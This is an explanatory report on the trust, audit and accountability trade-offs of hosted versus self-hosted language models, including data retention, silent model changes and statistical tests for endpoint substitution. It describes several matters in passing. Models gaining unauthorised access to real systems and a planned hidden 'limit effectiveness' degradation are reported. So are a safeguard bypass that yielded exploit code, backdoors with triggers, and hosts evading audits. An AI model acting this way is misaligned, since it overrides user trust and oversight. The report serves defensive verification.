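# Trust in hosted and self-hosted AI models: third-party risk, audits of weights, and legal accountability

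## Who holds the model, the data and the responsibility

An organisation can use a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, in two broad ways. It can use a hosted model by sending its text over a network to a company that runs the model, or it can self-host by running a copy on computers it controls. The choice affects who can read the text, who can alter the model and who has to answer when the model causes harm. Different parties often hold the model, the data and the responsibility, and an organisation that brings one of these in-house may leave another where it was, or lose it.

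### Weights, software and the API

The core of a model is its weights, a very large collection of numbers. A developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek sets them through training, in which software processes enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that text well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the number of weights in the billions, and Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that downloadable models range from under one billion to nearly three trillion.

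The weights determine how the model turns input into output, but they are a file and can't run on their own. Inference software loads them into memory, converts the user's text (the prompt) into numbers, carries out the calculations and turns the result back into text. Both the weights and the software around them can contain mistakes or be sabotaged.

Customers use a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), an agreed way for one program to send requests to another. The customer's software sends a prompt and gets an answer back, usually at a price per token (a word or a fragment of one). *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that with the direct APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer decides what information customers get and how they can adapt the model. An interface can also hide extra layers. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues,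 2025) gives the example of content filters, which can skew a user's view of how well the model itself performs.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, which is less than "open source" suggests. Anyone who has the source code of ordinary software can read it and build the program again. Weights are the product of training, and someone who has them without the training data can run and modify the model but cannot retrace how it came to behave as it does. According to ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, most of the leading Chinese models have public weights and inference code, but their complete training data are not public. The press uses the terms loosely, and The Indian Express' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* distinguishes open source from open weight by whether a company has published its code or its weights.

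Open-weight licences differ in what they let users do with a model. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is released under the MIT License, which permits unrestricted commercial use, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Other open-weight licences restrict commercial use.

### Five arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the customer sends prompts to the company that trained the model, and that company pays to store and run it. Developers of closed models, who keep the weights to themselves, offer this kind of service, but so do some open-weight developers. A person typing into DeepSeek's app is using DeepSeek's computers, even though the weights are free to download.

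A developer can also sell its model through a cloud company, which rents out computing power. The customer then usually deals with the cloud company, which sends the bill and runs or manages the machines. The terms and the technical set-up determine whether the developer can also see the prompts.

Anyone may download an open-weight model, so a company that had no part in making it can serve it to customers as a third-party host. Airbnb says its limited use of Chinese open-weight tools goes through approved American vendors, SAN reports. If those vendors run the models themselves, Airbnb is using third-party hosts.

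In the fourth arrangement, a developer licenses a proprietary model for installation on the customer's hardware. The customer then holds the file but may be unable to open it, because the developer may encrypt the weights or forbid inspection in the licence. This arrangement is easy to overlook because most customers use closed models through the cloud, and Marchandon's *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills* describes closed models as accessible only from there.

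Last, an organisation can download an open-weight model for free and run it itself, but it must pay for the computers. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running DeepSeek v3 locally required at least $256,000 of specialised processors, not counting servers, and that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, required at least $200,000 at reduced numerical precision. Much smaller models ran on a personal computer. The same paper counts rented cloud machines as self-hosting and uses "local hosting" only for hardware the organisation owns. On a rented machine, the customer chooses the software but the cloud company physically holds the computer. The last two rows of the table assume that the customer owns the hardware.

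| Arrangement | Who sees the prompts | Who can change the model | Who can inspect the weights | Who has signed a contract with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public | The developer |
| Developer's model through a cloud company | The cloud company; under some terms the developer too | The developer; the cloud company chooses which versions to offer | The developer; possibly the cloud company | The cloud company, sometimes with the developer's terms attached |
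| Open-weight model at a third-party host | The host | The host | Anyone, for the published copy; only the host, for the copy in use | The host |
| Proprietary model licensed to run on the customer's hardware | The customer | The developer, through updates; the customer as far as the licence and packaging allow | The developer; the customer as far as the licence and packaging allow | The developer |
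| Free open-weight model on the customer's hardware | The customer | The customer | Anyone | Nobody; a public licence sets the terms |

The column on inspection corresponds to security researchers' distinction between black-box and white-box access. Black-box access means being able to send inputs and read outputs, but not see the weights. White-box access means being able to read the weights and the model's internal calculations as it runs. A customer of a closed hosted model has only black-box access. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has both, though being able to read billions of numbers doesn't mean it can understand them. A customer of a third-party host can download and study the published weights, but the host may be running something else.

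### Confidentiality, integrity and recourse

People who ask whether they can trust a model may be asking about confidentiality, integrity or recourse. Confidentiality concerns who sees the data. Integrity concerns whether the model does what it appears to do. Recourse concerns who is accountable for harm and whether an injured party can recover anything from them.

In February 2025, South Korea's data protection authority temporarily pulled DeepSeek's chatbot from the country's app stores. SAN reports that the authority had found the company transferring user data to firms in China and the United States without consent. Those transfers happened through DeepSeek's own service, whereas a copy of its weights on a customer's server has no connection to the company unless the surrounding software provides one. Samm Sacks, a China technology expert quoted by Semafor, says that what matters for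 safety is "who owns and operates" the server, regardless of who made the model. She is largely right about confidentiality, but her remark goes too far on integrity, because the same weights have the same tendencies on any server.

A backdoor is a deliberate integrity failure, in which someone plants behaviour in a model that appears only under a condition they choose. This condition, called the trigger, can be a word, a topic, a date or a situation. A model with a backdoor might summarise contracts accurately for months, but leave out the clauses that count against a certain company whenever that company's name appears. Newspapers also use "backdoor" for a covert route by which a foreign state collects data. ITPro mentions critics who suspect Chinese models of serving Chinese intelligence in this way, but cites no case of it. The two kinds of backdoor need different defences, because cutting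 the server off from the internet stops data from flowing out but doesn't stop the model from omitting clauses.

Suppose a law firm is summarising several hundred contracts from a company that its client wants to buy, and needs to know which ones the other party to the contract can cancel after a sale. At first the firm sends the contracts to an open-weight model run by a third-party host. Later it downloads the same weights and runs them on a server in its own building.

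Confidentiality improves a great deal, because the host used to receive every contract and now no outside company has to. This is the usual reason for such a move. Falconer (2026), who works for the software vendor Confluent, lists legal work, healthcare and finance in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* as fields where sending data to an external API is often not an option. The data-centre operator Digital Realty made a similar choice. It built an internal chat tool on open-weight models and never lets customer data into closed outside ones, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026). The law firm can still leak the files through its own staff, logs or backups, but those risks existed before.

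The change in integrity is much smaller. A model that tends to miss cancellation clauses in an annex will still miss them, and any backdoor in the weights comes with the download. Oliver Simonnet, a security researcher at CultureAI, told ITPro that self-hosting reduces some privacy risks without removing biases or technical vulnerabilities, and that it leaves the organisation to secure and maintain the model. The firm no longer has to rely on the host to say which model is running, the version stays the same until the firm replaces it, and the firm can have an outside specialist test the weights. But the firm now has to check the file's provenance, meaning the evidence of who made it and what happened to it before it arrived, and it still depends on other people's software and hardware.

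The law firm has less recourse with a free download than with a hosted model. If a summary omits a clause and the client loses money on the purchase, the client will look to the firm in either case, since the firm gave the advice. With a hosted model, the firm may be able to pass on some of the loss because the host signed a contract, however little that contract promised. Nobody has signed one for the free download. If the firm had licensed a proprietary model for the same server, it would have had most of the gain in confidentiality and still had a company to complain to, since recourse depends on the contract and hardly at all on where the model runs.

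### Adoption and price in 2026

A few years ago most companies could ignore these distinctions, because they bought from a closed developer and had few arrangements to choose from. Cost has changed that. On Vercel's gateway, a service that passes requests from applications to many different models, open-weight models handled 7% of the tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, as Gillin reports. They accounted for only 14% of the spending in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

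Those shares imply that open-weight tokens were about 87% cheaper than closed ones on average. An average open-weight token cost 0.25 times the overall average price (14/56), and an average closed token cost about 1.95 times that price (86/44), a ratio of roughly 0.13. Marchandon summarises a study by the consultancy Capgemini that also found an 87% gap, and that put open-weight models at 72% of September traffic and 27% of spending on OpenRouter, another such gateway.

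The price gap between comparable models is much narrower. Tunguz (2026) compared list prices in July and found the median open-weight frontier model only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. Much of the 87% gap therefore comes from which models people choose for which work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, suggests as a rule of thumb that people use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for bulk work.

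A rising open-weight share in gateway adoption figures is no evidence that companies are running models on their own machines, because a request that passes through a gateway goes to someone's hosted service. The count is also rough, since Vercel's report on July, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), included only four open-weight developers and valued every request at list price.

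Individual companies report substantial use of open models in production. AT&T's chief data and AI officer said in an interview carried by The Indian Express that open models went from 20% of the company's AI use in May to 40% by September, with savings of up to 80% on AI costs. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and, according to Infostart, aims to reach 70% on open models within a year. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have also confirmed production use.

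It is hard to say how common open-weight models are in large companies. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found them "far from the norm" there in August, though more popular in heavily regulated industries. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran one in production in June. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites a much higher figure from a Mozilla report, with 57% of large enterprises using open models and 73% using closed ones. Different definitions of use may explain some of the difference.

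Most of the money still goes to closed developers. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that, among businesses whose spending the payments company can see, 44.8% paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found in a September survey that 27% of the enterprises that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

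## What a hosted provider can see, change and withdraw

A business that uses a hosted model can't hide its prompts from the provider, because the model needs readable text to answer. The business can only limit how long the provider keeps the text and which employees may read it. Following one of the law firm's contracts through OpenAI's or Anthropic's service shows how well those limits work.

### The path of a prompt

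The firm's software encrypts the contract with HTTPS, as web browsers do, so the network companies that carry it see only scrambled data. That protection ends when the message reaches the provider or one of its subcontractors. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its dedicated American and European addresses, so Cloudflare handles the readable contract before OpenAI does.

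A firm that has promised to keep client files in one country has to ask both where a provider stores the files and where it processes them. In November 2026 OpenAI let eligible customers store data in any of ten regions, but it ran models within the chosen region only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. If a London firm chose the United Kingdom, OpenAI would store the firm's contracts there but might process and temporarily hold them in another country.

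Next, the provider's processors run the model on the text. Encryption in transit doesn't protect the text here, because whoever controls the machine can in principle read what it is processing. If the model calls an outside tool, such as another company's database, that company receives part of the text and keeps it under its own policy. OpenAI may also save intermediate calculations, even for customers on its strictest retention setting, so that the model doesn't have to process a long contract again for every follow-up question. It encrypts these calculations and keeps them on the machine for at most 24 hours.

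Automated filters called classifiers check prompts and answers for signs of misuse, and the provider may keep a log so that it can investigate later. OpenAI keeps its logs, which may contain both the contract and the summary, for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's default is less clear. Its *API and data retention* states that the company doesn't keep prompts and answers by default, apart from those sent to its most capable models, but also labels 30-day retention "standard". A customer would be wise to check its own account's setting.

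Both companies also offer zero data retention, under which they store no prompts or answers once they have replied. Customers have to request it, and it doesn't cover every feature. In November 2026 the two companies documented these periods:

| What the provider holds | OpenAI API | Claude API (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | 30 days for the most capable models and under the "standard" setting |
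| Prompts and answers with zero data retention | Nothing after the reply, with exceptions | Nothing after the reply, with exceptions |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Batches of requests for later processing | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Content held longer for safety reasons | As long as reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to two years once the filters flag it |

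The rows on files and batches matter to the law firm. A programmer who has to summarise several hundred contracts will naturally upload them as files and submit the requests as a batch, but neither company's zero-retention arrangement covers those features, and Anthropic doesn't block requests that use them. The firm's partners could therefore negotiate zero retention and still leave every contract on Anthropic's servers for weeks.

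Zero retention has exceptions. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises that its staff can't review customers' content, except for images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also notify a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for zero retention. Its staff may then read what the filters flag.

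Anthropic made a much broader exception on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. It required all conversations with the model to be kept for 30 days, including those of customers who already had zero retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems flag, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter.

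After businesses objected, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a reversal in September, but its headline overstates the change. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that in November, 30-day data retention was still the default for these models. Eligible customers could use them with zero retention for a limited time, under an arrangement that Anthropic may modify or withdraw.

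For customers who buy Claude through a cloud company, the exact product can determine who handles the data that these rules require. The data stays with Amazon on Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic handles it on the similar-sounding Claude Platform on AWS.

The provider deletes the log at the end of the retention period. The customer can't see the deletion and has to trust the provider to do it. A court can also order the provider to keep data it had promised to delete.

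### Changes on the provider's side

The provider decides what runs under a model's name in its API. It can replace the weights without changing the name, or store the existing weights less precisely, which saves memory and slightly alters the answers. It can rewrite the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's text. It can also send some requests to a different model or add filters. OpenAI offers some models under dated names, such as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, which let a customer stay on one version for a while. But the dated name fixes only the model version, and the software and hardware around it can still change.

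Faults in that surrounding machinery degraded the answers from Anthropic's models for several weeks in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that from 5 August about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers, which were configured for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

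Two more faults came from updates in late August. One made models occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or make obvious errors in code. The other sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration, and it was hard to track down because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's own tests missed the degradation, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, the company announced on its status page that it had identified the causes and deployed fixes (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025).

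Anthropic counted misdirected requests but did not report how much worse the answers were. The counts varied a lot depending on how customers accessed the model, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, so two customers using the same model could have had quite different experiences. Anthropic also said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers have to take that on trust, though they can catch some changes by regularly rerunning a fixed set of test questions.

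Rewriting a system prompt takes far less work than changing a model. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for the version that replies to users on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began making claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed its review process. It was the company's second such explanation that year, after an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

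xAI responded by publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, which lets outsiders see a change but doesn't stop the company from making one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that by July xAI had itself told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. These instructions belonged to xAI's own chatbot. A business that builds on an API normally writes its own system prompt, though the provider can add instructions that the business doesn't see.

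Anthropic planned a hidden change of its own with Fable 5. It disclosed in the system card, the technical document published with the model, that Fable 5 would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. A deliberately weakened answer would have looked like an ordinary one to a customer doing that kind of work. The programmer Willison (2026), citing a report in Wired, recorded that by 11 June, after an outcry, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible. He would have preferred the company to drop the limits altogether.

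Anthropic tells users when a security classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic put the share of sessions affected at under 5%, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Three weeks later, it added a stricter classifier that also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A software company that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would therefore have got a somewhat different service under the same name in July.

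### Retirement, suspension and cut-off

Providers retire old models and features because each one ties up hardware and staff. Customers then have to move to a replacement and retest their software. OpenAI shut down its Videos API, which generated video clips, on 24 September 2026. Under its documented policy until then, customers had 48 hours to download a clip, and OpenAI kept it for another 30 days for abuse monitoring after customers lost access.

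Providers usually give notice before retiring a model, but Fable 5 was suspended with almost none. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government, which cited national security authorities. The directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) used a script to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute and logged the first failure at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived.

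According to 9to5Mac, new sessions in Anthropic's own apps moved to another model, but API requests returned an error. A customer's software stopped working until someone changed the model name in it. Buying through a cloud company didn't help, since Anthropic later had to restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the "safety issue" and that Fable could return as soon as possible. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company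 had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all eight could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the suspension did little to keep the technique from attackers. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back.

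The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reports. Access returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the cut-off. Other providers' customers may also face restrictions, because Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to consider whether they need their own controls on the nationality of a model's users.

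A provider can also drop a single customer. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026), OpenAI said it intended to stop providing its models to Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and proposed 12 November as the end date. Cursor had about eleven weeks to prepare, far longer than Fable's users got, but programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor stood to lose that access because of a takeover they had no part in.

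Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of a model in this way. A government can still ban its use or distribution, but the file stays on the disk, and the software that depends on it keeps running while lawyers determine what the ban requires.

### The security case for hosting

A provider that can break a service for all its customers at once can also repair it for all of them at once. When Anthropic corrected the routing fault in 2025, its customers didn't have to install anything. In June 2026 it trained a new classifier in under three weeks, and by its own account the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Every Fable 5 user had that protection as soon as access returned. With an open-weight model, someone has to write the fix, and then each organisation that runs a copy has to hear of it and install it.

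Providers can also see patterns that no single customer could. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through, and each looks fairly harmless alone. Someone who steals a company's login details may use its account to attack others. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company can detect such misuse only by comparing activity over time and across accounts, which was its reason for demanding 30 days of data. The law firm that runs a model on its own server sees only its own traffic, and quite possibly nobody reviews it.

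This kind of monitoring reduces customers' confidentiality, and both companies have been trying to limit the loss. OpenAI began testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers in August 2026. The customer stores the conversations or holds the encryption keys, automated systems search for suspicious patterns, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards similarly lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts and sends alerts to their own security teams. Its phased release was due to begin in the autumn. Either system would give the law firm more confidentiality, though the model would still have to process the readable contract on machines outside the firm's control.

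OpenAI has security staff on call around the clock, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, and Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and a large staff doesn't rule out serious failures. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Still, a provider with a night shift has a decent chance of noticing an intruder at three in the morning, while a law firm with one IT administrator is unlikely to. If such a firm moved the contracts in-house, it could easily make them less safe unless it also paid someone to look after the server.

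## How a customer can check a hosted model without its weights

A provider can change a hosted model without telling anyone, and a customer with only black-box access can't inspect the weights. The customer can still compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, use a service whose hardware signs a statement about the software it runs, or rely on someone to whom the provider has given internal access.

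### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Suppose the law firm sends its contracts to a third-party host that advertises a particular open-weight model, but suspects the host is running a cheaper one. The firm can download the published weights, run them on a rented machine for an afternoon and ask both models the same questions. One differing answer would prove nothing, because inference software normally picks each word at random, using probabilities computed from the weights, so even the genuine model's answers to the same prompt vary.

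So the firm has to ask many times and compare how often each answer comes up. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. The firm starts by assuming that both sets of answers come from the same source, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. At the 5% level, it rejects the assumption if that figure is below 5%.

Say the question is whether a certain contract allows cancellation after a sale. The reference copy answers yes 60% of the time and the host's model 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap (the test's power), the firm needs this many answers from each copy:

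n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

A few hundred short answers cost very little, so this is a good way to catch a host that has swapped the model for everybody, but it is very unlikely to catch rare changes. If the host altered the answers to one prompt in 10,000, a test of 385 varied prompts would have less than a 4% chance of including one of them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of queries needed as ln(1/δ)/(εq), where ε is the share of requests the host alters, q is the chance that an altered answer gives the host away, and δ is the tester's accepted risk of missing the change. With ε at one in 10,000, δ at 5% and every altered answer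 recognisable, the tester needs about 30,000 queries. If only one altered answer in ten is recognisable, the tester needs about 300,000.

Even those figures assume that the alterations fall at random. If a backdoor activates only when a contract names a particular company, the firm will miss it with prompts that never mention that company, however many it sends. Searching for planted behaviour through an API is much harder than detecting random alterations.

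*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) extended the comparison from single answers to whole passages. The researchers asked each copy to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia, about ten times per snippet, and scored the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions where their characters matched. If a copy is genuine, its continuations should resemble the reference's about as closely as the reference's resemble one another. The test adds together the average similarities within the two sets, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The result stays near zero for a genuine copy and grows as the two models diverge. On models the researchers deliberately altered, a version of the test that compared tokens had a median power of 77%.

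"Model Equality Testing" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, covering four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model from OpenAI. Running one set of prompts on an endpoint cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, a co-author of the paper, is also a co-founder of that company. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

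### Different answers from the right weights

A host that fails such a test may still be running the right weights. It may store them less precisely, or its inference software may have a bug. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the open-weight model Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used inference program, and found that its ability to call outside tools was "broken" at first. The service run by Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, had just completed thousands of requests without a badly formed tool call. Moonshot now offers hosts tests for such faults and plans a public leaderboard of the results, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

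System prompts make these tests even less reliable. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added system prompts to genuine models and found that the test from *Model Equality Testing* wrongly rejected them 67% of the time. A newer test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), did so 53% of the time. Some of the 11 endpoints that failed in 2024 may therefore have been serving Meta's weights with a system prompt added.

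Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by ignoring the text. They offered a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and recorded which one it chose. These preferences differ between models and barely change when a host adds a system prompt, so the false-positive rate fell to 7%. However, they tested added prompts on only five models, and the method works only on models that can use tools.

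A tester can also check which known model the answers most resemble. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) collected one-word answers from 94 models to requests such as "Name a bird" and counted how often each model gave each answer. Forty answers were enough to pick out the right model 92.5% of the time. In October 2026, he tested 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models on the gateway OpenRouter, at a total cost of $7.20, and found that 92 matched the advertised model.

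The other four endpoints show that a mismatch needs further investigation before it can support an accusation. One was probably the advertised model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Two remain unexplained, and one of those is a developer's own API. The fourth advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched Google's Gemma 4, and when Parikh asked for its name, it replied "Gemma 4" in two of three attempts. The bill provided conclusive evidence, because models divide text into tokens differently. OpenRouter charged three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly as for Gemma 4, while genuine Llama 4 Maverick endpoints counted 15, 40 and 21. The host told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. The endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October.

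Customers can read their own bills in the same way. Parikh sent the one-line question "What is today's date?" to many models through OpenRouter, and was billed for 12 input tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4o but 1,247 with xAI's Grok 4.7. Someone was adding over a thousand tokens that the caller hadn't written. The count doesn't show what the added text contains or whether xAI or OpenRouter added it. A provider can also add text without charging for it.

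### Closed models and their resellers

The law firm could run its own reference copy because the weights were public. Nobody outside the developer has such a copy of a closed model, but if the firm buys access to a closed model through a reseller, it can at least use the developer's official API as the reference.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked the models behind what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell models such as GPT-5 without documenting where their answers come from. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested three of them closely. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The researchers caution that a match with another model's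 fingerprint is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints models with questions about obscure numerical facts. A model often repeats the same wrong figure, while other models tend to give different ones, so a consistent mistake helps identify it. The method found 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms inconsistent with the official service. Checking GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, cost about $0.67 once the questions were prepared.

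| Study | Services tested | Endpoints | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Llama models at nine hosts, summer 2024 | 31 | 11 | 35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three unofficial resellers | 24 | 11 | 46% |
| Fang and colleagues | Six reseller platforms | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| Parikh | Open-weight models on OpenRouter, October 2026 | 96 | 4 | 4% |

Parikh's main test only identifies which of 94 models an endpoint most resembles, so an endpoint can pass despite differences that the 2024 test would have flagged. The 4% therefore doesn't show that hosts have become more honest. When he compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 (23%) stood out.

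A customer that buys directly from the developer has no independent reference, so it can only compare the service with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this on services that report token probabilities. They sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift means that something has changed. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 test.

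Researchers watched 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be more stable. The researchers had no way to confirm the changes. When asked, two hosts declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and it needs probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter reported. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for probabilities by using prompts whose answers shift noticeably after even a tiny change to the model, and reports a trial on 131 endpoints.

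### Hosts that try to avoid detection

All of these tests work best when the host isn't trying to evade them. A dishonest host may avoid detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated a host that did this with 10% of requests. Older tests, adjusted to tolerate honest differences in settings, never detected the substitution using 200 requests.

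The company's own method scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the outliers. It had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substituted model in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one of the other three, the host used the previous release of the same model, and the method never detected the switch, even with 400 requests. The company adapted the rival tests itself, so its comparison with them should be treated with some caution. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used to check closed models.

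A host can also learn to recognise the test. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that if the questions are public, a host with a list of them can send those requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Fang and colleagues suggest that testers write new questions and keep them private. The law firm could also use old contracts as test material, since they look like its normal traffic.

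Checking is much easier if the provider shares its seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare average behaviour from checks in which the provider and the tester use the same seed. With the seed and a reference copy of the model, a tester can regenerate a particular answer and see whether it matches closely, instead of collecting hundreds of answers. However, the providers that customers most need to check probably won't share their seeds.

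### Statements signed by the hardware

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several of these evasions. Zhang and colleagues note that it also evaluates protected hardware as a remedy. This hardware, called a trusted execution environment, encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never holds. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software the machine has loaded.

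The law firm's check would work roughly as follows. The host publishes its inference software and the software's measurement, a short number calculated from every byte of the program, so that any alteration gives a different number. When the machine starts, the processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic, signs a separate report. The firm's software checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the published one. If the signatures are valid and the measurements match, it encrypts the contract so that only the protected machine can read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this combination of signed reports from the processor and GPU on Nvidia's recent hardware.

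This would give the firm better evidence of integrity and also more confidentiality, because the host isn't supposed to be able to read the contract. But if the software loads the weights from a separate file without checking them, the measurement doesn't cover them, and the attestation identifies only the program. *PAL\*M* (2026) is one attempt to extend attestation to properties of the model itself.

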